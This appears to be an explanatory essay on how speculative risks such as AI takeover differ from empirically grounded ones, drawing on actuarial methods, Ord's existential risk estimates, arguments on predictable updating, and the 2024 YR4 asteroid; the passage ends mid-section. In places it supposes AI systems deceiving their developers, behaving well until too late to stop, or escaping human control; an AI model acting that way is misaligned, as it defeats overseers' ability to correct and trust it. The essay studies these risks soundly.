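# Speculative and Empirically Grounded Risks: How Predictably They Differ, and What That Means for AI Safety Priorities

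## What separates a speculative risk from an empirically grounded one

A risk is empirically grounded if people can estimate its likelihood from past events or from a model tested against observation. It is speculative if estimates of its likelihood rest mainly on argument, analogy or projection, because nobody has observed a comparable event. The word "speculative" describes the evidence and does not mean that the harm is unreal. Artificial intelligence (AI) poses both kinds of risk, and people who agree about what AI can do today may still disagree sharply about which risks deserve funding, research and legislation.

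AI-assisted fraud is already documented. Criminals use AI to clone voices, write convincing messages and fabricate videos of celebrities recommending investments. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) received 22,364 AI-related complaints through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, with losses of about $893 million, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those losses.

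There are no recorded cases of humans permanently losing control of AI systems, so counting cases cannot settle how serious the risk is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Some experts regard human extinction as a plausible result. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch the danger first.

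### From car crashes to a probability

Insurers have the most practised method for calculating expected losses from past harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company insures 100,000 cars for a year and receives 5,000 claims costing $20 million in total. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2001) gives the formula for claim frequency as F = kC/E, where C is the number of claims, E is the number of exposure units (here, one car insured for one year) and k is a convenient scale. If k is 100, the frequency is 5 claims per 100 car-years. The average cost of a claim, or severity, is $4,000. Multiplying the frequency per car, 0.05, by $4,000 gives an expected loss of $200 per car. Actuaries call this the pure premium, which the actuarial textbook *Basic Ratemaking* (2016) gives as total losses divided by total exposures.

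The company's files are a track record, which is a record of how often a harm could have happened and how often it did. Both counts are needed, because 5,000 claims would mean something quite different if the company insured 10 million cars.

The company must also decide which drivers to count together. A 19-year-old with two speeding tickets and a 50-year-old with none should not pay the same price, so insurers sort customers by age, driving record, miles driven, location and other factors listed by the American Academy of Actuaries. The drivers an insurer treats as similar enough to a new customer form a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. Choosing this class takes judgement even in car insurance, because a very narrow class has too few drivers for a reliable estimate, while a very broad one mixes drivers who differ in ways that affect their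 risk.

Loss of control has a claim count of zero under the same procedure, but a zero count can still be informative. If a million car-years passed without a crash, the insurer would learn a great deal, because any crash rate above about three per million would produce that record less than 5 per cent of the time. The harder problem is measuring E, because it is unclear what counts as one exposure to loss of control. It could be a year of operation, a newly released model or a single task, and each choice gives a different answer. Past systems were also weaker than the ones people worry about, so their history may belong to a different class, much as a teenager's clean record on a bicycle is of little use to a car insurer. Some critics conclude that AI extinction has no reference class at all.

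Another difficulty, according to *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), is that many possible catastrophes from the most advanced AI are ones nobody has yet imagined, so analysts cannot assign them probabilities. A simple insurance model of catastrophe adds up the losses from however many events occur in a period. It needs a rate of events and a distribution of losses per event, and analysts can estimate neither without knowing what the events are. Drug regulators usually do know. Liver damage, for example, is a familiar harm that doctors can detect with a laboratory test, and the open question is how often a given dose causes it. Loss of control of AI is a catastrophe people have imagined, but the term covers many different scenarios.

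### Randomness and ignorance

An insurer who knows the crash rate perfectly still cannot tell which driver will crash. Risk analysts call this randomness aleatoric uncertainty, and they call ignorance of the odds themselves epistemic uncertainty. Most real problems contain some of each.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) uses a six-sided die to distinguish speculative risks from empirically grounded ones. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe.) An observer has seen three faces of the die, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. The observer could reasonably estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, since one of the three visible faces has one. But anywhere from one to four of the six faces could have a star.

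The answer of 1/3 depends on the assumption that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Somebody who gave each hidden face an even chance of a star would answer 5/12, or about 42 per cent. Both figures are credences, meaning degrees of belief in a claim, expressed as probabilities. The 42 per cent is also a prior, the credence a person holds before considering a given piece of evidence. If that person then finds that one hidden face is blank, their credence drops to 1/3. Two observers with different priors would reach nearly the same number after thousands of recorded rolls, but before any rolls their answers depend almost entirely on their priors. The same is roughly true of estimates of AI catastrophe. Lohn contrasts AI catastrophe with cyber intrusions, which happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics.

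The economist Frank Knight drew the classic version of this distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to be grouped this way. A champagne maker faces risk. Nobody can predict which bottles will burst, but the share that does is so steady that the maker treats the loss as an ordinary cost, like wages. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory faces uncertainty, because no group of past factories is similar enough to supply the odds. People still commonly use "risk" for both situations.

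Knight conceded that the distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty may have no practical use for someone facing a single decision, who forms an opinion, turns it into a fraction and acts on it as on any other odds. This is a good reason to put numbers on unprecedented harms, because a government that declines to state a credence about AI will still act as if it had one. Knight nonetheless thought it "fatally misleading" to treat such a fraction as an objective probability. He also conceded that a sensible person rarely regards one gamble as wholly isolated, except when a whole fortune or a life is at stake. Human extinction is the extreme case of that exception, because there is no larger pool of outcomes across which to spread the loss.

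### A scale from counts to judgement

The line between speculative and empirically grounded risks is also blurred. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight allowed for "all gradations" between a uniform group of insured lives and a unique act of judgement, and pointed out that people can always group cases into a class if they define similarity loosely enough. The six risks below run roughly from the best grounded to the most speculative.

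| Risk | What the estimate mainly rests on | Where it is most likely to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Road deaths | Counts of deaths, set against population or miles driven | Cars, roads or habits change |
| Climate extremes | Weather records, and physical models that scientists check against them | The climate leaves the range that anyone has observed |
| Asteroid impact | Telescope surveys, tested laws of motion and the crater record | Astronomers have missed some objects |
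| Reactor accidents | Failure rates of components, joined in a chain of assumptions, with a few real accidents as a check | Engineers leave a way of failing out of the chain |
| Engineered pandemics | Natural outbreaks as an analogy, plus judgement about what attackers want and can do | The analogy fails, or attackers' abilities change |
| AI takeover | Argument, laboratory studies and expert judgement | Almost any step |

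A tested model can ground a risk estimate even when the harm has no track record. For example, no human society has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to endanger the whole planet. Astronomers can still estimate the risk well, because they can count asteroids of different sizes and predict their paths with laws they have tested on other objects in the solar system.

The risk of a reactor accident is less empirically grounded. In *Science and trans-science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) described how engineers estimated the probability of a catastrophe when they could not measure its frequency by counting past cases. They drew a tree of possible accidents, each beginning with the failure of a component, such as a control rod bearing. Many of these components had known failure rates from testing. The engineers calculated a probability of around one in 10 million per reactor per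 year. Weinberg distrusted this estimate, partly because nobody could prove that the tree included every way for a reactor to fail. If the engineers had overlooked a single failure mode with a probability of one in 100,000 per year, the true figure would be about a hundred times their estimate.

Even the individual steps leading to an engineered pandemic are hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems can supply expert-level laboratory instructions, but that it remains difficult to assess how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold attackers back.

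An estimate of the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, can take the same form as the reactor calculation. It multiplies the probability that systems become capable of takeover, the probability that they would then attempt it, and the probability that they would then have the opportunity. Component tests constrain many of the probabilities in a reactor tree, but very little constrains these, and small disagreements compound when they are multiplied. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a group of concerned participants put it at 0.25, a 250-fold difference. Two people who differed by a factor of only 6.3 at each of three steps would end up just as far apart. The groups may not have reasoned this way, but a gap of that size need not mean that they see the problem in fundamentally different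 ways.

Risks also move along the scale from speculative to empirically grounded. The FBI did not record AI involvement as a category of complaint in 2023 or 2024, but it now publishes a table of complaints involving AI.

### Likelihood, severity and how well anyone knows them

Debates about AI often conflate how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, and how well anyone knows either, but these can vary independently.

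Severity can be easier to estimate than likelihood. Carpenter and colleagues quote a US government exercise that asked insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the wind speed and the 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and insurers could make the estimate without knowing how likely the attack was.

The size of an empirically grounded risk can still be very uncertain. The FBI observed that investment scams cost victims more than $8 billion in total, while those with a reported link to AI cost $632 million, and inferred that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. The Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure for such fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).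 The federation's estimate for all online scams and crimes exceeds the reported total by about the same ratio, which suggests that it applied a general correction for under-reporting rather than measuring AI fraud separately. Even so, the record establishes that the harm is real and costs at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

Two experts can also give the same probability while knowing very different amounts. Lohn proposes that experts give three numbers that add up to one: how certain they are of a catastrophe, how certain they are that none will occur, and how much they do not know. An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 has a settled view. Another who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 has almost no evidence, and the little there is favours no catastrophe by three to one. Both could say 25 per cent if asked for a single probability. They might act alike if they had to act tomorrow,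 but the second expert has far more reason to fund research first.

The problem is worst for a tail risk, an outcome of low probability and very large harm. Suppose one hazard kills 1,000 people every year, and another has a one in 8 million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive. Both kill an average of 1,000 people a year. A year or two of death records would expose a tenfold overestimate of the steady hazard. A tenfold error about the rare one could go undetected for as long as humanity exists, because there would be no deaths to count before the one event that killed everyone. All existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, share this problem to some degree.

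### Questions that science can pose but not answer

Weinberg called questions of this type "trans-scientific", meaning that they concern matters of fact and can be stated in the language of science, but science cannot answer them. His first example was low-level radiation. Experiments at high doses suggested that 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that regulators then accepted, would raise the mutation rate in mice by 0.5 per cent, provided that the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose. Confirming this directly at the usual 95 per cent confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. The reactor estimate has the same problem. Weinberg noted that one might run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to observe a failure rate of one in 10 million. At that rate, the experiment would yield about one accident.

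Weinberg listed two obstacles besides cost. Some questions are hard to answer scientifically because their subject varies too much, especially when the answer depends on what particular people will do. Others are about what is valuable, which measurement cannot decide. All three obstacles apply to AI takeover. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, the outcome depends on the choices of companies and governments, and how much present benefit to give up for safety is a question of values.

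A letter in *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. This is a good objection, and it matters for AI. Researchers can already study whether a given model deceives its overseers under test, but they may not be able to learn how a whole society would respond to a system that escaped control until one does. Weinberg advised using science to resolve every part of a dispute that it can, and leaving only the rest to adversarial hearings and politics.

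Governments setting AI policy must often choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting, perhaps too long, for strong evidence. If speculative and empirically grounded risks differ in predictable ways, that choice becomes a little easier. Do people worry most about the risks they understand least? Do risk estimates tend to fall when evidence arrives, or does that depend on the kind of risk? How much can we learn about a catastrophe that has not happened from forecasts, laboratory experiments and records of AI incidents? Do the public and policymakers treat projected harms differently from observed ones, and are they right to? How should a funder or regulator divide limited effort between harms that have been counted and those supported only by argument?

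## Why worry about speculative risks tends to move in predictable directions

People who study threats to humanity's survival tend to worry most about those they find hardest to analyse. The best-known ranking is in *The Precipice* (2020). The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated how likely various hazards were to cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years, and put the total risk at one in six. Nearly all of that risk comes from the hazards in the first four rows of the table below, for which researchers have little or no past record to work from.

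| Hazard | Ord's estimate | What people have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Arguments, analogies and the behaviour of existing systems |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Natural outbreaks, laboratory escapes and past weapons programmes |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | Nothing specific to the hazard |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology or a permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 | Mostly argument |
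| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Known arsenals, near misses and models of the aftermath |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Tested climate models and past changes in temperature |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Records of population, resources and wildlife |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Past pandemics and 2,000 centuries of human survival |

"Unaligned AI" here mainly means misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. Unforeseen risks are joint second, at about 33 times the figure for nuclear war, although researchers can't study a hazard before someone identifies it.

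These figures are Ord's personal estimates, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size could make the figures for AI and engineered pandemics equal, but the AI figure would still be at least 11 times the one for climate change. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), an online commentary, suggests that a factor of three is surprisingly narrow for such a topic. If the AI estimate were ten times too high and the climate change estimate ten times too low, the two risks would be equal.

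The two rows for pandemics show how much difference a track record can make. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity in each century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. Natural risk must therefore be low, although air travel and modern medicine make the record a less exact guide to pandemics. The record does not cover engineered pathogens, which are new. But in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord also gave a reason for the gap that does not depend on missing evidence. He said that evolution does not favour viruses for killing their hosts, whereas a person designing a weapon may want to kill everyone. Part of the ranking could therefore reflect real differences in danger.

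### Why the unstudied risk so often comes first

In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Ben Garfinkel (2022), a researcher in AI governance, argues that this pattern is unsurprising. He thinks it reasonable to give each of the few dangers that sound serious at first around a 10 per cent chance of being a major risk, meaning one that leads to existential catastrophe by default. Anyone who does so should also think there is about a 90 per cent chance that a much clearer understanding would be reassuring. Most of the dangers that people can study closely will therefore come to look less serious, while worry about those that are hard to study will stay at roughly its initial level.

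Overpopulation is his example of a danger that faded. In the 1960s and 1970s, many serious people feared that it would soon bring disaster. Someone who had just heard of *The Population Bomb*, a famous book warning of this, might reasonably have put the chance that overpopulation was a major risk at 10 per cent.

Climate change is much easier to study than AI. Climate researchers have models that have been somewhat accurate, evidence of how humans and other species cope with different climates, and precise concepts such as temperature and sea level. People who worry about misaligned AI have relied on arguments with vague concepts such as "intelligence" and "objectives", on rough analogies, and on evidence from AI systems that may differ greatly from later ones. Garfinkel wrote that even if misaligned AI posed very little risk, it is hard to see how anyone could become really confident of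 that. Ord himself called AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book". In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal notes that AI has caused too few deaths to give a useful trend.

A simple model shows how strong Garfinkel's effect can be. Suppose that several dangers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being a major risk, and that research reveals the truth about all but one. If all the studied dangers turn out harmless, the unstudied one ranks first, with a credence of 10 per cent against zero for the rest. With n studied dangers, the chance of this is 0.9 to the power n, which is 73 per cent for three and 59 per cent for five. If people picked the top danger at random from three studied dangers and one unstudied one, they would choose the unstudied one only 25 per cent of the time.

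Real research is rarely this conclusive. Suppose a study gives a reassuring result for 90 per cent of false alarms and 20 per cent of major risks. If our credence that a danger is a major risk starts at 10 per cent, there is an 83 per cent chance of a reassuring result, which lowers the credence to 2.4 per cent, and a 17 per cent chance of an alarming result, which raises it to 47 per cent. If three dangers are studied this way, there is a 57 per cent chance that all three results are reassuring. The unstudied danger still ranks first more often than not, but less often than before and by a smaller margin.

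This pattern can result from sound reasoning. Garfinkel said he was describing how a rational person should think, in reply to a reader who thought he was describing a flaw in human psychology. He gave the example of two slot machines, each with a 10 per cent chance of being the kind that pays out. Players never see the payout, but they can investigate the machines. The first has a model number, so a call to the manufacturer will probably reveal that it never pays. If it does, a rational player should then prefer the second machine, which has no markings to investigate.

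A person can likewise expect that clearer thinking would probably show AI to be no worse than other risks, and still work on AI first, because they cannot yet rule out the small chance that it is far worse. Garfinkel accepts that such a person will probably look over-worried in hindsight.

In the model, the unstudied danger has a 10 per cent chance of being a major risk both before and after research on the others. Its place at the top is therefore no evidence that it is dangerous, and nine times out of ten it will be harmless. But showing that people fear AI because they cannot analyse it does not show that the fear is misplaced. That would require some evidence that AI is safe, which is hard to get.

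Garfinkel's effect would occur even if nobody made errors. Errors in the estimates would make the problem worse, because the highest of several error-prone estimates is likely to be too high, as titotal (2026) argues in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*.

### Is 10 per cent too high a place to start?

A commenter on Garfinkel's post accepted his general point but not his number. Many ideas prompt the thought that something might be a huge threat to human survival, and the commenter expected to dismiss about 99 per cent of them later. Suppose that those 99 per cent fall to a credence of 1 per cent, and that the remaining 1 per cent turn out to be certain to kill everyone. The starting credence should then be:

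0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% = 1.99%

Garfinkel replied that he meant 10 per cent only for the most plausible dangers, and that he would start below 1 per cent for something like the collapse of honeybee populations. The commenter had already agreed that 10 per cent could be reasonable if many people had thought hard about a danger and were still worried. But when a danger is hard to study, their continued worry is weaker evidence than it seems, because it may be a first impression that they have had no chance to correct.

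On the commenter's figures, people should worry less, but the unstudied danger is even more likely to rank first. If five dangers each have a 99 per cent chance of falling to 1 per cent, there is a 95 per cent chance that all five do. The unstudied danger then ranks first, but only at 2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for each of the others. A person might reasonably ignore so small a difference and work on whichever problem they could do most to solve.

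The result also depends on the number of dangers. If seven dangers each start at a credence of 10 per cent and people study them all fully, there is a 52 per cent chance that at least one proves to be a major risk and overtakes the unstudied one. Another commenter made this point about the slot machines, arguing that a player with enough of them should eventually find one that is certain to pay. Garfinkel agreed, and said his argument works only for a short list of dangers. He suggested nuclear war, misaligned AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change, and overpopulation or the exhaustion of resources.

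The same commenter suggested that uncertain risks might also look large because society stops activities it knows to be very dangerous. With those confirmed dangers gone, the largest remaining risks would be ambiguous ones. This probably happens with some technologies, but nuclear weapons are an obvious exception.

The model's assumption of independence is also doubtful, because several false alarms give people some reason to trust the next one less. Suppose that a person's 10 per cent credence in the unstudied danger is based on the equivalent of one real threat in ten past alarms. After five more false alarms, the record is one in 15, or 6.7 per cent. The danger would still rank first, but the person's credence in it would have fallen by a third without anyone learning anything about it directly. Whether it should fall that far depends on whether alarms about AI belong in the same reference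 class as alarms about overpopulation.

People also start with very different priors about AI risk. Garfinkel noticed that some people who are very worried about AI ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone. They seem to start with a prior near 50 per cent, which evidence would have to lower. Garfinkel starts with a low prior and wants arguments to raise it.

A high prior can have a reasonable basis. One commenter argued that people can find good evidence about how powerful a technology will become, even if they cannot tell whether it will cause extinction. The commenter thought 50 per cent might be a reasonable starting point if AI systems are likely to become more powerful than humans. Other people believe the existing arguments come close to proving that AI will cause extinction by default, and Garfinkel acknowledges that his argument does not apply well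 to them.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for policymakers, argues against using such numbers at all. If that is right, Garfinkel's 10 per cent deserves no more weight than Ord's. People would still have better reasons to dismiss some dangers than others, but they could not say how much more to worry about the rest.

### How a fair estimate can have a likely direction

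Garfinkel's argument does not imply that people who think they will probably be less worried later should be less worried now. Gregory Lewis explains why in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, an essay that partly inspired Garfinkel's post. He starts from the rule that a rational person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might hold tomorrow, each weighted by its probability. If that average were lower than today's credence, the person should lower their credence now. But the rule does not require rises and falls to be equally likely.

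For a danger that starts at 10 per cent and that research will settle completely, the calculation is:

0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 100% = 10%

The person will probably lower their credence by 10 points, but they might raise it by 90. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel out. Statisticians call such a lopsided spread of possibilities skewed. A skewed spread allows a predictable update, which is a change of credence whose likely direction a person can foresee. Someone who dropped to zero in anticipation would dismiss the one danger in ten that turns out to be real.

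Skew is common when a question has a deadline. If a government has a 1 per cent chance of falling in any given month, the chance that it falls within a year is 11.4 per cent. If it survives the first month, the chance that it falls in the remaining 11 is 10.5 per cent. Each month, a good forecaster has a 99 per cent chance of lowering the estimate a little and a 1 per cent chance of raising it to 100 per cent.

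Predictable updates also occur without a deadline. Lewis imagines a forecaster who, months before a French presidential election, gives Emmanuel Macron a 60 per cent chance of winning. The next piece of news might raise this to 63 per cent or lower it to 54 per cent. For those two figures to average 60, good news for Macron must be twice as likely as bad. Someone who thinks Macron will probably win should also think that the news will probably favour him. By the same reasoning, a person who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to find it less likely as they learn more.

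Lewis was responding in part to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI. Yudkowsky had mocked people who slowly change their minds in directions others foresaw years earlier, and had suggested that a sane person's beliefs would change at random. He may have meant only forecasts about AI, but in general, beliefs should have no likely direction of change only in special cases, such as when a person has no idea which of two outcomes is more likely.

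Steady drift can still be a sign of poor forecasting, because people who are slow to absorb news also drift in one direction. Lewis would distinguish slow updating from good forecasting by checking calibration over many questions. Events that a forecaster rates at 80 per cent should happen about 80 per cent of the time, whether that was the first estimate or the tenth. Nobody can run this check on estimates of human extinction, but researchers can run it on the same forecaster's answers to other questions.

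It is also hard to judge who was right early. Suppose that forecasters correctly rate each of ten events at 90 per cent, and one overconfident person rates them all at 99 per cent. Nine of the events happen. In those nine cases, everyone else moves towards the overconfident person's view, and that person may look like a visionary. But the miss on the tenth event adds so much error that their score is worse than the other forecasters', at 0.196 against 0.180 on a standard measure of error. People who were alarmed about AI before most others should not treat the spread of alarm as proof that their original estimates were accurate.

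### Why many people will grow more worried

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expected many people's worry about AI to rise. He described how people tried OpenAI's GPT-4 model after its release, were impressed, and became much more worried about misaligned AI. This was reasonable if they had not expected AI to improve so quickly. But people who already expect AI to improve a great deal should take that into account now, rather than wait until the improvements frighten them.

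Carlsmith thinks people often fail to do this because they accept a claim in the abstract without feeling that it is true. Soldiers going to war may sincerely say they expect to see friends die, and still be shocked when it happens. He noticed a similar gap in his own thinking. A friend told him that artificial agents would soon be living in simulated worlds, and he agreed. Months later, he saw a paper in which 25 AI agents in a game-like town organised a Valentine's Day party. He then felt more inclined to believe that humans live in a simulation, even though the paper had told him little he did not already expect.

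His main numerical example concerns GPT-6, which was hypothetical at the time. A person is 80 per cent sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the chance of doom, meaning an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, at 50 per cent. If it is not, they would put it at 10 per cent. Their credence today should be:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

This person has an 80 per cent chance of becoming more worried, by 8 points, and a 20 per cent chance of becoming less worried, by 32 points. The average change is zero, so the likely rise is consistent with Lewis's rule.

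Now suppose that the same person thinks about GPT-6 only vaguely and guesses that a scary-smart model would mean a 20 per cent chance of doom. Their overall credence is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10%, or 18 per cent. When they encounter the actual scary-smart model, their credence is 50 per cent. If bets about doom could be settled, they could predictably lose money. They might agree in advance that, if GPT-6 is scary smart, they will sell a ticket that pays $100 if doom occurs for $30. They expect to value the ticket at $20, but when the time comes they value it at $50 and have to sell it for $30.

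The averaging rule also limits how likely a large rise can be. Suppose a person's credence is 1 per cent and has some chance, q, of ever reaching 10 per cent. Imagine that they freeze it the first time this happens. In all other cases their final credence is at least zero, so the average is at least q × 10%. That average must equal today's 1 per cent, so q cannot exceed 1 in 10. In general, a credence has at most a 1 in x chance of ever growing x-fold. For example, a person at 1 per cent should think they have at most an even chance of ever reaching 2 per cent.

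This is a demanding rule for people with very low credences. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at 0.00002 per cent, or one in five million. (Thorstad later called this too generous, and was not convinced that estimating AI risk makes methodological sense.) Someone with that credence should expect at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1 per cent. They would have to be almost certain that no future model, accident or research finding could make them even slightly worried. The rule applies equally to extreme pessimists. Someone who is 99.99 per cent sure of doom should expect at most a one in 100 chance of ever falling to 99 per cent.

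A person who breaks the rule is not necessarily being foolish now. Someone who goes from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent may have seen evidence that they had rightly considered very unlikely, or they may be overreacting. They may also have chosen the first number without much thought, in which case Carlsmith advises them to admit the mistake rather than keep their new estimate low for the sake of consistency.

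He also warns against applying the rule too literally to tiny probabilities. Someone pressed for the probability that the next US president will be a potato might say one in 10^50 and, a second later, one in 10^40. That ten-billion-fold increase shows only that people do not have precise numbers in mind for such questions.

### Up first, then down

Garfinkel and Carlsmith can both be right because they are mainly concerned with different evidence. Some evidence is about whether powerful AI will arrive, and some is about whether it is dangerous. Carlsmith's older figures, from 2021, separate the two questions. He put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65 per cent. Since this kind of doom requires advanced AI, his figures implied that the chance of doom if it arrived was 5 ÷ 65, or about 8 per cent.

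Suppose, for simplicity, that people find out whether the technology arrives before they find out whether it is dangerous. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 2021 figures could then expect one of three outcomes.

| What happens | Chance | Credence in doom |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI does not arrive by 2070 | 35% | 5%, then 0% |
| It arrives and causes no existential catastrophe | 60% | 5%, then 8%, then 0% |
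| It arrives and causes one | 5% | 5%, then 8%, then 100% |

Worry will most likely rise and then fall. It has a 65 per cent chance of rising, and if it does, a 92 per cent chance of falling afterwards. The rise is also small, so a jump from 5 per cent to 50 per cent when advanced AI arrives would need a further explanation, such as new evidence about the danger or a mistake in the original figures.

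Ord's estimate for AI has the same structure. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it combined a roughly 50 per cent chance of creating something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20 per cent chance of losing control of the future if that happened. Proof that such a system was coming should therefore double his estimate from 10 to 20 per cent, after which it would have an 80 per cent chance of falling. Someone who shares his 20 per cent figure for losing control, but is already sure that such systems will arrive, should put the risk at 20 per cent now and expect no further rise of this kind.

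Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with this comparison. A boat is heading down a river, and the people in it think there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign after a mile that says so. There is an 80 per cent chance that they will see no sign and become more worried, because their estimated chance of dying will rise to 10 per cent, though they will still probably survive.

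The comparison holds only if the people in the boat cannot hear how big the waterfall is. With AI, some evidence about danger can arrive early, because researchers can test weaker systems for behaviour such as deception. Suppose that, as soon as advanced AI arrived, people could use a test as accurate as the imperfect study described above. Someone who started at 5 per cent would go to 1.8 per cent after a reassuring result and 40 per cent after an alarming one. Including the chance that advanced AI never arrives, their credence has a 90 per cent chance of ending up below 5 per cent. So if people learn about arrival and danger at the same time, their credence will probably fall, as Garfinkel's argument would suggest.

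Some people who worry about AI think reassuring test results mean little, because a capable system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. This could be true, but it constrains what they can believe about alarming results. Carlsmith recalls hearing someone in 2018 say that they would accept evidence as a reason for concern but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort. This violates the averaging rule, because if finding deception would make a person more worried, looking for it properly and not finding it should make them at least slightly less worried. They can treat a clean result as almost worthless only if they also think an alarming result was very unlikely or would have told them little.

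The danger itself can change, but all these calculations treat it as a fixed fact that people gradually discover. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord attributes part of the fall in climate risk to better evidence and part to lower emissions, and he thinks world events have increased the risk of nuclear war. If worry about AI leads companies to solve a safety problem, a later fall in the estimated risk will not show that the worry was excessive.

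### Whether to trust a more frightened later self

Carlsmith soon decided that his 5 per cent estimate was too low, and more than doubled it. He had asked himself how he would feel when facing machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, and he expected to be more than 8 per cent worried. It is unclear whether anticipated fear is a good reason to change an estimate, because someone who says 20 per cent now and expects to say 50 per cent once such machines exist could fix the inconsistency either by raising the first number or by resisting the second.

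Carlsmith generally defers to his later self, who will know more about how things turned out. He admits this is a judgement call, since a person with a phobia of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they are on the plane, and they should not raise it in advance. He also thinks deference should apply in both directions, so a person who expects to find advanced AI less frightening when they see it should not dismiss that reaction as bias while trusting the opposite one.

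Familiarity can also make people too calm. Carlsmith suggests that when AI does something that once sounded alarming, people may conclude that it cannot be the dangerous thing they had imagined, because it is happening in the ordinary world they know.

His comparison with war supports a narrower conclusion than he draws from it. He would trust a journalist to report the number of casualties, but a soldier to explain what a casualty means. The soldier's experience is good evidence of how terrible war is, but it does not make the soldier a better judge of how likely another war is. Similarly, direct experience of a powerful AI system might help someone understand how bad a loss of control would be without helping them much to estimate its probability.

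The later self's view deserves more weight when it comes with a specific observation that would be more likely if AI were dangerous than if it were safe, such as the discovery that a system had deceived its developers. The feeling that AI has become real doesn't count if the person already expected AI to become that capable. An estimate that swings between 20 and 30 per cent every few days probably reflects the person's mood. For a rational person, the chance of ever rising from 20 to 30 per cent is at most two in three, and the chance of ever falling from 30 back to 20 is at most seven in eight, so the chance of going up and down ten times is less than half of 1 per cent.

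People who fear flying can check their fear against the record of plane crashes. There is no similar record for AI catastrophe, so people have no direct way to tell whether their fear of it tends to be too strong or too weak. Someone who cannot decide between the views of their present and future selves could give them equal weight. In the GPT-6 example, they would put the chance of doom at 35 per cent if the model proved scary smart, halfway between 20 and 50, and their overall credence today would be 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 10%, or 30 per cent. If GPT-6 then turned out to be as frightening as they had expected, they should stay at 35 per cent unless they had also learned something new about the danger.

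## What happened to past risk estimates once evidence arrived

The reasoning so far suggests that most frightening possibilities will look less serious after people study them, and a few will look much worse. Past warnings offer a rough test because some included numbers and dates that people can compare with what happened.

### An asteroid that reached 3 per cent

A telescope in Chile detected asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and automated systems soon calculated a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to cause severe local damage, according to the European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). The estimated chance of a collision more than doubled in three weeks and then fell almost to zero in five days. The figures below come from Sky at Night Magazine's *Asteroid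 2024 YR4*.

| Date in 2025 | Estimated chance of hitting Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.2% |
| 7 February | 2.3% |
| 17 February | 2.6% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.005% |

NASA reported in *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) that 3.1 per cent was the highest impact probability it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. ESA's own estimate peaked at 2.8 per cent and ended at 0.001 per cent.

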